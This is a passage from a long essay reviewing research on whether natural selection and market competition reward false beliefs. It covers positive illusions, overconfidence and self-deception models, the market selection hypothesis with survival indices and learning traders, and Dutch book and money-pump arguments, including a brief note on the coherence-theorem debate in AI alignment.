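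McKay and Efferson conclude that biased beliefs can be adaptive only if something prevents minds from having accurate ones. For instance, the necessary brain circuits might use too much energy. If an animal is bound to misjudge when an approaching object will arrive, it does better to guess too early than too late, though an accurate estimate would be better still. A limit on how an animal makes decisions could also make biased beliefs adaptive. If it could flee only when it thought a predator was more likely than not to be present, it would ignore a 2% risk, so greatly overestimating that risk might save its life.

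Experiments can help separate beliefs from choices. In *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) found that people changed their choices when one mistake cost more than the other. The researchers also tried to prime participants to suspect hidden agents more readily, a bias that some psychologists think evolved to protect people from predators and enemies. The priming had no detectable effect on choices.

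Their mathematical model suggests why such biases may be hard to find. Suppose people receive hints about whether a place is dangerous and think the hints are right 90% of the time, but a bias makes safe places look dangerous, so in a safe place the hints are right only 80% of the time. Anyone who starts out thinking the chance of danger is above 1/8 will still move towards the truth on average. The bias stops them from becoming sure that the place is safe, but it does not convince them that it is dangerous.

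### Positive illusions

The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued in 1988 that healthy people have "positive illusions", meaning that they think too well of themselves, overestimate their control over events and are too optimistic about the future. In a survey of 828,516 American high-school students in 1976–77, 70% rated themselves above average as leaders and only 2% rated themselves below average. A quarter placed themselves in the top 1% for getting along with others.

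Results like this don't always show error. Cokely and Feltz, in *Adaptive diversity and misbelief*, note that most drivers can be better than average because a small number of drivers cause most accidents. If four drivers have no accidents and a fifth has ten, the average is two, and four of the five drivers do better than that. McKay and Dennett reply that people also overrate themselves on traits that are not skewed in this way.

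An illusion counts as adaptive only if it also helps its holder. The most striking evidence that illusions can help comes from a study of gay men with AIDS in the late 1980s. Men who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than those who scored low. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, time since diagnosis, number of symptoms and the men's own reports of their health. But some men may have accepted death because they noticed a decline that these measures missed, so the study can't establish that denial kept the others alive.

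McKay and Dennett also think that illusions about other people could strengthen families. In one study, 95% of people rated their partner more favourably than the average partner. In another, 86% of parents thought their child had more good qualities than the average child, and parents with such views tended to be more satisfied as parents. Plausibly, happy couples stay together and satisfied parents take better care of their children, but neither study measured how many children survived.

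These beliefs meet the tests better than ordinary optimism does. An optimist may apply for many jobs and eventually get one, but each time the expectation of success is false, the application simply fails. By contrast, a patient's unrealistic hope might itself calm the body's reaction to stress, and a parent's inflated opinion of their child might itself lead to more care. Even then, the benefit comes from holding the belief rather than from its being false, since a parent whose child really is gifted would benefit just as much from thinking so.

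The philosopher Ruth Millikan doubts that even positive illusions are an example of competition rewarding false beliefs. People who overrate their chances may try harder and succeed more often, but she compares this to taking steroids, which improve performance while harming the body. Such people might do better to switch to something they are good at. She also asks why evolution would need a false belief to motivate people when it could have given them stronger motivation directly. Stronger motivation is a change in what people want, so the dispute is partly about whether selection would work on beliefs or on values.

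In their reply, McKay and Dennett say that evolution often compensates for one flaw with another, perhaps because the direct repair was unavailable or took too many resources. They admit that nobody yet knows whether it takes fewer resources for a mind to misinform itself or to keep accurate information and adjust its policies. The psychologist Gary Marcus suggested instead that positive illusions may be a by-product of a general habit of clinging to existing beliefs. McKay and Dennett answer that the benefits of the illusions might help to preserve that habit, even if it first arose for some other reason.

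There is also evidence that the illusions are less common than psychologists once thought. Justin Kruger and two colleagues pointed out that people overrate themselves at easy tasks, such as using a computer mouse, but underrate themselves at hard ones, such as programming or telling a good joke. Students think they are more likely than others to live past 70 but less likely to live past 100. If illusions existed to make people feel good, they should not disappear when the outcome is more desirable. McKay and Dennett suggest that different situations may favour different biases, but that would need evidence in each case.

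Later research has given the illusions mixed support. Michael Dufner and colleagues, in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (2019), combined results from 299 samples with about 127,000 people. Those with inflated views of themselves tended to be happier and less depressed. They also made a better impression on strangers, but not on people who had long known them. The benefits to mood therefore look fairly solid, but the social benefits may last only until others see that the self-view is inflated. Neither finding shows that inflated self-views lead to more descendants.

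### Overconfidence in a fight

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) presents a model in which selection favours contestants who overrate their own strength. Two individuals can each claim the same prize, worth r. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one gets the prize.

| Who claims the prize | Stronger one receives | Weaker one receives |
|---|---|---|
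| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the stronger | r | 0 |
| Only the weaker | 0 | r |
| Both | r − c | −c |

Each contestant estimates the other's strength with some error and claims the prize if it thinks it is stronger. In the simplest version of the model, the error always has the same size and is equally likely to be too high or too low. The result depends on the ratio of the prize's value to the harm from a fight. If the ratio is above 1.5, the only stable population consists of overconfident individuals, who overrate themselves by exactly the size of the error. If it is between 1/3 and 1.5, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals is stable, and so is an unbiased population if errors are small enough. If it is below 1/3, stable populations include underconfident individuals.

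In a more realistic version of the model, small errors are common and large ones rare. Selection then favors overconfidence when the prize is worth more than about 0.7 times the harm from losing a fight, and underconfidence when it is worth less. Accurate self-assessment is stable only at exactly that threshold, which falls to 0.45 if the winner of a fight suffers only a fifth of the loser's harm. Larger errors about the rival also lead to larger biases about oneself.

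Overconfidence helps contestants in this model because they follow a crude rule of claiming the prize only if they think they are stronger than their rival. Suppose the prize is worth 2 and a fight costs 1. A contestant has a 40% chance of winning a fight, but there is a 30% chance that the rival will not claim the prize at all. Claiming it is then worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (0.4 × 2 − 1) = 0.46 on average. The contestant should therefore claim the prize even though it is probably weaker than its rival, but under the rule it will do so only if it wrongly thinks it is stronger.

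By weighing the prize against the risk, a contestant with accurate beliefs could do just as well as an overconfident one. Johnson and Fowler recognise that overconfidence is a shortcut for this calculation, and argue that evolution may have favoured it because it was simpler or faster. Their model therefore shows how selection can favour a false belief when selection can't improve the decision rule, but not that a false belief would beat an accurate one in a contestant free to use any rule.

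Rivals in this model can't detect a contestant's overconfidence, so it doesn't frighten them. Johnson and Fowler stress that they left out bluffing to show that overconfidence can be an advantage without it.

### False beliefs that influence others

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others. If subtle signs give liars away, someone who believes their own story won't show them. McKay and Dennett knew of no direct evidence for this theory in 2009, and a preliminary study by McKay and others suggested the opposite. Strangers met briefly and then played a game in which each could cooperate with the other or exploit them. Players could double the stakes with one partner, and they were less likely to choose people who scored high on a test of self-deception. But the study looked at who seems trustworthy, and self-deception might be more useful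 for seeming talented.

The economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this second possibility in *Deception and self-deception* (2019), in two experiments with a total of 688 participants. After the participants did a difficult mental task, the researchers told half of them that they could earn money by convincing other people, face to face, that they had done well. When asked privately how well they had done, this half were significantly more overconfident than the rest. Expecting to persuade someone had made them more confident, or at least made them report more confidence in private.

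The researchers also gave participants partly random feedback, which made some more confident than others by chance alone. The more confident participants were then more persuasive. This is better evidence for Trivers's idea than a correlation would be, since chance feedback can't make anyone more able. It leaves open whether self-deception would still help over a longer period, when people could check each other's claims and misjudging their own ability would have consequences.

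Yuval Heller and Eyal Winter, also economists, study the general conditions under which competition rewards false beliefs in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (2020). In their theory, each player has a fixed way of misjudging what the other will do and chooses the action that would be best if that misjudgement were correct. The biases are in equilibrium if neither player could gain by having a different one, taking into account how both players would behave after the change.

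Two firms that sell the same product make a good example. Each chooses how many units to produce, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units. A firm that expects its rival to produce x units maximises its profit by producing (12 − x)/2. If both have accurate beliefs, each produces 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. Now suppose the first firm is convinced, whatever the evidence, that the second will produce nothing. The result depends on what the second firm knows and believes:

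| Situation | First firm's output | Second firm's output | Price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have accurate beliefs | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| First is biased, second doesn't know | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| First is biased, second knows | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Both have the same bias | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the second firm doesn't know about the bias, the first firm produces too much and its profit falls by 4. If the second firm does know, it cuts its output from 4 units to 3. This raises the price by 1 and earns the first firm 6 more on its six units, leaving its profit 2 higher than it would be with accurate beliefs. The biases are also in equilibrium, because no other fixed output would earn the first firm more once its rival had responded, and the second firm can't earn more than 9 against a rival that always produces 6.

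The false belief helps its holder because the rival can detect it and respond to it, and because the holder gains more from that response than it loses from the error. Self-deception helps a job candidate in an interview under the same conditions. The candidate's confidence has to show, it has to affect the interviewer's decision, and the job has to be worth more than whatever the candidate loses by overrating themselves. The advantage can disappear when many such agents compete. In the last row of the table, both firms have the bias, neither gives way, and both earn nothing.

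### Keeping private beliefs private

Lying is often better than self-deception. Critics of Trivers have pointed out that someone who lies about where food is can still go and eat it, while someone who believes their own lie will look in the wrong place. Suppose that convincing an interviewer is worth 10 and that an honest candidate has no chance. A self-deceived candidate succeeds 60% of the time but loses 2 through bad decisions elsewhere, for an average gain of 4. A liar who succeeds 50% of the time gains 5 on average. If interviewers get better at spotting lies and the liar's success rate falls to 30%, the liar gains only 3, and self-deception becomes the better strategy.

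In this comparison, self-deception helps agents who are bad at hiding what they think. An agent who could hide its beliefs perfectly would be as convincing as the sincere candidate and would also avoid the bad decisions, for an average gain of 6.

Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016) let overconfidence and bluffing evolve separately in a contest like Johnson and Fowler's (*The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*). Each player has a real strength, a belief about that strength and a strength it displays to others. Players decide whether to claim a prize by comparing their believed strength with the strength their neighbours display, and they copy the traits of more successful neighbours. Bluffing evolved to a higher level than overconfidence in every network of players the researchers tried.

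But overconfidence persisted even though players could bluff without it. When nobody punished bluffers, the players who bluffed least died out first, and then the more overconfident survivors did better. This is probably because players in this model take displays at face value. When everyone looks stronger than they are, a player who knows its own strength backs down too often, and overconfidence makes up for this. A player that could see through the bluffs would not need it. In some versions, players caught in a fight could lose their reputation and fall back to the lowest levels of bluffing and overconfidence. When punishment was certain and fights were frequent, overconfidence almost vanished.

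Another limit on pretence is that the rival has to believe it. Suppose the first of the two firms only pretends to think that its rival will produce nothing. If the second firm is fooled and produces 3 units, the first can secretly produce 4.5 and earn 20.25, more than the 18 it would earn by really holding the false belief. But if the second firm knows that the first can pretend, it will ignore the display and produce 4 units, and both firms will earn 16 again. The first firm would then need something its rival could check, such as a real and visible false belief, a binding contract to produce 6 units, or an owner well known for wanting a large market share for its own sake.

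## Do markets reward accurate beliefs, and which preferences do they reward too?

A false belief can help a firm with one rival if the rival notices it and gives way. In a large market this rarely works, because no trader is big enough to make the others change their plans. Traders with false beliefs make worse bets than traders with accurate ones.

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that markets select profitable firms, whatever the reasoning or motives behind their decisions. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". Milton Friedman wrote in 1953 that firms that act as if they were maximising returns prosper and expand, while others lose resources. In 1964 Paul Cootner extended the argument to investors, reasoning that traders who forecast prices better than others grow richer and that their trades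 pull prices towards the true value.

*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) traces the history of this idea, which economists call the market selection hypothesis. Formal models of selection among investors came much later, chiefly in papers by Lawrence Blume and David Easley in 1992 and 2006 and by Alvaro Sandroni in 2000. These models show that under certain conditions markets reward accurate beliefs, but also patience.

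### How bets move wealth

The simplest model comes from Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*. In each period either A or B happens, and the probability of A never changes. Traders buy tickets on the outcome. An A ticket pays 1 if A happens and nothing otherwise, and a B ticket does the reverse. (Economists call such tickets Arrow securities.)

Every trader has logarithmic utility, so doubling consumption adds the same utility for a rich trader as for a poor one. If the discount factor is 0.95, the trader spends 5% of their wealth in each period and invests the rest. The share of the investment that goes into A tickets equals the probability the trader gives to A, whatever the tickets cost.

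The price of an A ticket is then the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Suppose two equally patient traders start with equal wealth. The first thinks the probability of A is 0.5, and the second thinks it is 0.6. An A ticket costs 0.55 and a B ticket costs 0.45. If A happens, the first trader's share of the wealth falls to 0.5 × 0.5/0.55, or 45.5%. If B happens, it rises to 0.5 × 0.5/0.45, or 55.6%.

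Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, gives exactly the same numbers. A statistician who follows it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the statistician considers "the chance of A is 0.5" and "the chance of A is 0.6" equally likely and then sees A, the probability of the first hypothesis falls from 50% to 45.5%. Wealth in this market therefore moves between traders just as probability moves between hypotheses, and the price of an A ticket equals the statistician's forecast.

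Suppose that the true probability of A is 0.5, so the first trader is right. The logarithm of the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's falls by 0.182 whenever A happens and rises by 0.223 whenever B happens. On average it rises by 0.0204 a period, which is the relative entropy of the second trader's belief. After 100 periods with 50 As, the accurate trader has e^2.04 = 7.7 times as much as the other, or about 88.5% of the total. But there is about a 14% chance that A happens at least 56 times, which would put the mistaken trader ahead. After 500 periods with an equal number of As and Bs, the accurate trader has more than 99.99% of the total.

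The price in this market can't settle closer to the true probability than the most accurate trader's belief. If the only beliefs were 0.6 and 0.7, the trader who believed 0.6 would end up with nearly all the money and the price of an A ticket would settle at 0.6, although the true probability is 0.5.

### The survival index

The result also extends beyond logarithmic utility, which matters because most people's utility is not exactly logarithmic. The general version requires complete markets, meaning that traders can bet on every possible event, and bounded total resources, meaning that the total stays between fixed limits forever.

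In complete markets, traders go on exchanging bets until no further exchange would benefit both sides. For any two traders, this leads to the equation

β₁ᵗ × P₁ × M₁ = k × β₂ᵗ × P₂ × M₂

Here β is a trader's discount factor, t is the number of periods so far, and P is the probability the trader originally gave to everything that has happened since. M is the trader's marginal utility, the extra utility from consuming a little more now. The constant k depends on how much each trader started with. If the two sides were not equal, one trader would value consumption in this situation relatively more than the other, and both could gain by trading.

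The next step is to take logarithms and divide by t. If the events in different periods are independent, the law of large numbers then gives

(1/t) × ln(M₂/M₁) → s₁ − s₂, where s = ln(discount factor) − relative entropy

The number s is the survival index. If the first trader has the higher index, the ratio M₂/M₁ grows without limit. M₁ can't shrink to zero, because the first trader can't consume more than the total resources, which are bounded. So M₂ must grow without limit, which happens only if the second trader's consumption shrinks towards zero.

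The argument works for any utility function with three ordinary properties. More consumption is always better, each extra unit adds less than the one before, and marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Given these properties, only discount factors and beliefs determine which traders survive. The exact shape of the utility function doesn't matter, and so neither does a trader's attitude to risk. Blume and Easley (2006) prove this for complete markets generally in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*

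The trader with the highest index wins under this definition, although some papers reverse the sign so that the lowest wins. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006), a conference draft, uses "minimal" in a corollary where the underlying theorem requires the maximum.

The same draft also analyzes ties for the highest index. If the true probability of A is 0.5 and two equally patient traders believe 0.4 and 0.6, they are equally wrong, and only luck moves wealth between them. Each will at times own almost everything and at other times almost nothing, so the price keeps swinging between about 0.4 and 0.6. With more than three possible outcomes, a trader who ties for the highest index can still vanish if its beliefs lie in the middle of the others'. This can happen to a trader with correct beliefs who ties with more patient rivals.

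### Patience against accuracy

Because the index adds a term for patience to a term for accuracy, a patient trader with false beliefs can beat an impatient one with true beliefs. Suppose the two traders from before have different discount factors:

| | Accurate trader | Mistaken trader |
|---|---|---|
| Believed probability of A (the truth is 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Discount factor | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Logarithm of discount factor | −0.0513 | −0.0202 |
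| Relative entropy | 0 | 0.0204 |
| Survival index | −0.0513 | −0.0406 |

If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader typically has only about 0.5% of the total after 500 periods. With logarithmic utility, the accurate trader spends 5% of their wealth each period while the mistaken one spends 2%, and better bets don't make up for the difference. The price of an A ticket moves towards 0.6 and stays wrong. The accurate trader would need a discount factor above about 0.96 to win. A trader with a discount factor of 0.98 could believe any probability from 0.5 up to about 0.62 and still beat a perfectly accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.95.

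Patience is a preference, since someone can choose a smaller feast today over a larger one next year while holding accurate beliefs about both. So even in the model that most strongly supports the idea that competition rewards accuracy, competition also selects for patience, which can outweigh accuracy.

But whether traders spend their money on stamps, old coins or feeding the poor doesn't affect how well they do in the market. How much they spend does matter, so a trader who gives away 3% of their wealth every period falls behind one who reinvests it.

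Firms face a similar problem. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that a firm which maximises the expected value of its dividends will almost certainly fail in the end. Such a firm pays out any money above a certain reserve, and a long enough run of losses will exhaust any fixed reserve. Firms that pay out less have a chance of surviving forever. Blume and Easley describe this result as a reason to doubt that markets select for profit maximisers when profits are uncertain.

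Natural selection probably does not favour patience without limit. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), the anthropologist Alan Rogers calculated how patient evolution would make people. A child carries half of each parent's genes, so a benefit to the child counts for about half as much, in genetic terms, as the same benefit to the parent. If a generation lasts about 30 years, this implies a discount rate of a little over 2% a year, or a discount factor of about 0.98. Arthur Robson and Balázs Szentes disputed his calculation in 2008, but the contrast with the market model does not depend on the exact rate. The traders in that model live forever and keep all of their own savings, so more patience is always an advantage.

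### Attitudes to risk

Risk matters more when people do not choose how much to save. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how to make a gambler's wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. His rule is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a bet on heads pays even money. The Kelly rule says to bet 20% of one's wealth each time. A larger bet brings a higher average gain but a worse typical result:

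| Share of wealth bet each time | Average gain per bet | Typical wealth after 100 bets, starting with 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 7.5 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.03 |
| 100% | 20% | 0 |

All three gamblers know the true odds, but the second and third lose nearly everything because of their attitude to risk, or because they care about average wealth. In the ticket market, following the Kelly rule means dividing an investment in proportion to the true probabilities, which a trader with logarithmic utility and accurate beliefs does anyway.

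Economists measure attitudes to risk by relative risk aversion, usually written γ. It is 1 for logarithmic utility, lower for bolder people and higher for more cautious ones. Suppose the true probability of A is 0.6 and both tickets always cost 0.5. A bold trader with γ = 0.5 who knows the probability puts 69% of their investment into A tickets. A trader with logarithmic utility who wrongly thinks the probability is 0.65 puts in 65%. If both save the same share of their wealth, the mistaken trader grows richer, because 65% is closer to the ideal 60%. As with the foragers Ana and Ben, the result depends on the combination of belief and taste.

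The difference between average and typical wealth also explains a long dispute about "noise traders", who trade on worthless information. Bradford De Long and three colleagues argued in the early 1990s that noise traders could survive because they take more risk and so earn higher returns on average. They accepted that most individual noise traders would fall behind, but thought a lucky few would hold enough wealth for the group to survive. In the coin example, the gamblers who bet 50% have an average wealth of almost 14,000 after 100 bets, although the typical one has lost 97% of their money. A few very lucky gamblers account for that average. An infinite crowd would always contain some of them, but in any real crowd even the luckiest eventually lose their money. Blume and Easley prove a version of this point, in which the noise traders' combined share of the wealth eventually vanishes.

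Boldness can ruin a gambler, but attitudes to risk have no effect on the survival index because traders in the general model choose how much to save as well as how to bet. In the standard utility function, γ measures both dislike of risk and dislike of consumption that varies over time. A trader with a low γ bets too boldly, but also saves more when investment prospects are good. The online QuantEcon lecture *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* works through both effects for traders with the same tastes, and shows that when they are combined, only the accuracy of beliefs determines who wins.

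Some kinds of caution do not fit this utility function. People often prefer known odds to unknown ones. Scott Condie (2008) modelled traders who judge every investment by the worst of several probability distributions they consider possible. If total resources are uncertain and these cautious traders compete with ordinary traders who have accurate beliefs, the cautious traders vanish, even when the truth is well within the range they consider. If total resources are certain, they can survive, but only by avoiding risky bets, so they have no lasting influence on prices.

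### Missing bets

Accurate traders profit from other people's mistakes only if they can bet against them. Real markets are incomplete, meaning that traders can't bet on every possible event, and Blume and Easley construct an example in which this reverses the result. Two traders can save only by buying a single asset, which always doubles their money. One of them knows this, while the other remains convinced that it will triple their money. Both have a discount factor of about 0.35 and a γ of 0.5.

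With these tastes, people save more when they expect a higher return. The accurate trader saves a quarter of their wealth each period, and the optimist saves three eighths. Both earn the same return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's grows by half each period. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has 1.7% of their combined wealth after ten periods. If they could also bet on the return itself, the accurate trader would bet against the optimist and win.

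The optimist's mistake has the same effect as extra patience. An accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.43 instead of 0.35 would also save three eighths and do just as well. The effect also depends on γ. With logarithmic utility, both traders would save the same share whatever they expected, and with a γ of 2, the optimist would save less than the accurate trader and fall behind. So in incomplete markets, γ can decide who survives, even though this preference drops out of the survival index.

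Patience does not guarantee survival here either. Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay studied a market with only money and one risky asset, and found a case in which a patient trader with correct beliefs vanishes. But Sandroni found that traders with correct beliefs and logarithmic utility still have an advantage when markets are incomplete. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) presents a model in which less rational traders may persist, depending on how the different types of trader affect one another and which types face greater trading frictions.

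### Growing economies

The proof of the survival index also assumed that total resources are bounded, so it does not cover an economy that keeps growing. If resources grow at a rate g and traders have the standard utility function, Blume and Easley show that the index gains a term that depends on γ. Leaving out a part that is the same for everyone, it becomes

ln(discount factor) − relative entropy − γ × g

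In a growing economy, traders with a low γ have an advantage. People who expect to be richer later have a reason to spend more now, but this reason is weaker for traders with a low γ because they mind uneven consumption less. They therefore save more and gain on the others. In a shrinking economy, traders with a high γ have the advantage instead. Blume and Easley point out that this would be true even if the future were certain, so calling γ "risk aversion" is misleading here.

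Suppose the accurate trader has a γ of 3, and an equally patient trader who believes a probability is 0.6 when it is 0.5 has a γ of 2. If the economy grows by 1% a period, the growth term takes 0.03 off the accurate trader's index and 0.02 off the other's. The mistaken trader also loses 0.0204 for inaccuracy, or 0.0404 in total, so the accurate trader wins. If growth is 3%, the growth terms are 0.09 and 0.06. The mistaken trader then wins, because its total loss of 0.0804 is smaller than the accurate trader's 0.09.

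If everyone has the same γ, the growth term is the same for all, so accuracy again decides the result as long as they are also equally patient. This fits a more general finding by Kogan, Ross and colleagues in *Market Selection* that the hypothesis holds if either total resources or relative risk aversion is bounded, but can't be extended much further.

Real people's preferences vary, however, and in Hongjun Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008), a slight difference in preferences can let an investor dominate the market despite beliefs that remain far from the truth. Even when preferences are identical, Yan's calibrated model eliminates mistaken investors "excessively" slowly. In an example from QuantEcon, one trader has correct beliefs and another always overestimates economic growth by a tenth of its standard deviation. If they start out equal and have the same preferences,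 the accurate trader has a 76% chance of being ahead after 200 periods and a 98.7% chance after 2,000. If a period is a year, false beliefs could influence prices for far longer than any investor lives.

Competition can also favour a concern for status. Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, studies traders who care about their consumption relative to the general standard of living. If h is the strength of this concern, a trader's γ is replaced in the index by γ + (1 − γ) × h. For a trader with a γ of 3, an h of 0.5 reduces the effective value to 2, and an h of 1 reduces it to 1. In a growing economy, if γ is above 1, traders with this concern therefore outlast equally accurate and patient traders without it, because they have to bet on good times to keep up, and good times are more common than bad. If γ is below 1, the traders with the least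 concern survive.

Muraviev also gives a case in which the market rewards more accurate forecasts even though they come from a less accurate belief. Traders watch a public signal that has a correlation of 0.5 with changes in the economy's growth rate. In one numerical example, a trader who thinks the signal is pure noise outlasts one who thinks the correlation is 0.9, although 0.9 is closer to the truth than zero. The second trader overreacts to the signal, which makes their growth forecasts slightly worse than if they had ignored it.

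### Separating risk from time

A person could hate gambling and still not mind consuming a lot in one year and little in the next. Economists represent such people with recursive preferences, which have one number (γ) for the dislike of risk and another (ρ) for the dislike of uneven consumption over time. In the standard utility function, the two are equal. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička, 2020) shows that when they differ, traders with less accurate beliefs can survive or even take over the market, for a wide range of plausible values. This can happen even in complete markets where all the traders have the same preferences.

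QuantEcon works through an example in which one trader is right about economic growth and another thinks it is half a percentage point higher than it is. Both have a ρ of 0.67, and the result depends on their shared attitude to risk:

| Risk aversion (γ) of both traders | Who survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.39 | One of them, depending on luck |
| 0.39 to 1.47 | Only the accurate trader |
| 1.47 to 10.7 | Both |
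| Above 10.7 | Only the optimist |

Suppose γ is 5 and the optimist has lost almost everything. The optimist holds more of the risky asset, which pays a premium because other people dislike risk. This makes the optimist's wealth grow 0.5 percentage points faster than the accurate trader's. Larger swings in value reduce that advantage by about 0.2 points. The optimist also saves more because they expect better returns, which adds nearly 0.6 points. In total, the optimist's wealth grows about 0.8 points faster, so the optimist recovers. When γ is low, the optimist takes such large risks that the swings outweigh the other two effects.

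Both traders can survive only if γ is greater than ρ. Pessimists can also survive, but in a narrower range of cases, because they hold less of the risky asset and miss out on the premium. The market in this model can therefore favour a false belief over a true one, depending on the traders' preferences.

### How traders learn

So far the traders have had fixed beliefs, but real traders learn, some faster than others. Blume and Easley compare equally patient traders who all use Bayes' rule and all eventually learn the truth. One of them has to estimate more unknown quantities than the others, so it learns more slowly and its share of wealth shrinks toward zero. Each extra quantity divides its wealth, relative to its rivals', by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of time. After 10,000 periods, a trader who estimated one unnecessary quantity would have about a hundredth of a simpler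 rival's wealth.

*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) extends the comparison to the "no-regret" learning methods that computer scientists use. All its traders aim to make their wealth grow as fast as possible, so they differ only in how they learn. A trader's regret is the logarithm of the wealth they would have earned with the best fixed division of tickets, chosen in hindsight, minus the logarithm of their actual wealth. A no-regret method ensures that regret per period shrinks to zero, without any assumptions about what causes the outcomes.

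The difference between two traders' regrets determines the ratio of their wealth at any time, so a trader survives only if their regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a fixed amount. This is stricter than the usual standard in computer science, where a no-regret method is considered successful if it keeps regret to a multiple of the logarithm of time. If one trader's regret is ln(t) and another's is 2 × ln(t), both meet the usual standard, but after 10,000 periods the second has only a ten-thousandth of the first's wealth.

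Even a trader who knows the true probabilities has some regret, because the best division of wealth in hindsight is fitted to chance patterns. With two possible outcomes, this regret averages about a half and does not keep growing. A Bayesian trader who starts with a finite list of hypotheses does almost as well if the truth is on the list. If the list has three hypotheses, considered equally likely at the start, the Bayesian always has at least a third of the wealth of a trader who knew the truth. Such a Bayesian survives and drives out any no-regret learner whose regret keeps growing.

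The result reverses if the truth is not on the Bayesian's list. The Bayesian then becomes certain of the closest hypothesis and keeps losing ground at a steady rate. Easley and colleagues simulated a market in which the true probability was 0.7 and the Bayesian considered only 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. Its rival, a no-regret learner, had 0.7 among its options. In the first 10,000 periods, the Bayesian held at least half the wealth about half the time, because it settled quickly on 0.8, which is nearly right. In the second half of a million-period run, the no-regret learner held almost all the wealth almost all the time.

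Bayesian learning is fragile in other ways too. A trader who gives new evidence slightly too much weight in some periods and slightly too little in others never settles on the truth, even if these errors average out to zero. And if the true probabilities change, a Bayesian who has become almost certain of the old ones may take a very long time to change their mind.

Easley and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to add a tiny probability to every hypothesis after each update, so that none ever disappears. The other is to run a no-regret method alongside the Bayesian one and switch to it permanently if the Bayesian method falls too far behind. In a stable environment where the true hypothesis is among those considered, both remedies keep regret within a constant, at least with high probability or on average. Traders who allow for the possibility that all their hypotheses are wrong can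 therefore survive in a market that eliminates slow learners.

These traders disappear because they reinvest everything, so small differences in growth compound. Similarly, language-model agents in *Economy of Minds* (2026) go bankrupt if they bid more than they earn. But where firms' past profits do not affect what they can do next, as in some auctions and online shops, a slow learner may earn less than its rivals but can stay in business indefinitely.

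## What do opponents punish, false beliefs or bad values?

A trader with false beliefs loses money in a market even if nobody has noticed the mistake. An opponent can also deliberately seek out and exploit an agent whose beliefs or preferences contradict one another, who knows less than the opponent, or who cares about something the opponent can damage. An agent may lose in this last way even if all its beliefs are true.

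### Sure losses

Suppose someone thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.6 and the probability of no rain is also 0.6. They will pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and another 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. The two tickets together cost 1.20 and pay 1, so the buyer loses 0.20 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and a bookmaker can offer one without knowing anything about the weather.

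Preferences can lead to sure losses too. Suppose Finn prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a tart and a tart to an apple, and will pay a penny to swap anything for something he prefers. He starts with an apple and swaps it for a tart, then the tart for a banana, then the banana for an apple. He now has what he started with and is three pennies poorer. This is a money pump, and an opponent can repeat it until Finn runs out of pennies.

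To be safe from Dutch books, an agent must have probabilities that obey the laws of probability, and it must update them by Bayes' rule. In the rain example, the probabilities of rain and no rain must add up to 1. But 0.6 and 0.4 do, and so do 0.99 and 0.01, whether the agent is in a desert or a rainforest. Bayes' rule doesn't restrict what the agent believed before it saw any evidence (its prior). Money pumps also leave goals open, because they exploit cycles in an agent's preferences. An agent that ranks outcomes by how many grains of sand it has counted has no such cycle, and neither does one that ranks them by how many people are in pain, whether it prefers more or fewer.

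A bookmaker can also exploit two people who are each consistent. If one neighbour gives rain a probability of 0.6 and another gives no rain a probability of 0.6, the bookmaker can sell each a ticket that pays 1 if they are right, collect 1.20 and pay out 1. In *Coherent Behavior in Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) call a sure gain that requires simultaneous deals with several players "arbitrage against the group". The neighbours can prevent this by agreeing on a probability, but that probability may be wrong.

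### The dispute over coherence

Some AI alignment researchers go further and argue from these examples that advanced AI systems will avoid sure losses and will therefore act as if they were maximising expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem establishes this. Dutch book arguments restrict beliefs but not preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices fit expected utility theory if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but exploitation is not part of their theorem.

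The completeness axiom requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Thornley's counterexample is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who was indifferent would choose the egg if it came with an extra dollar. If they still prefer neither with the dollar added, their preferences are incomplete. Such preferences are not unusual in decision theory. *Shape of Incomplete Preferences* describes ways to represent them with sets of probabilities that statisticians also use.

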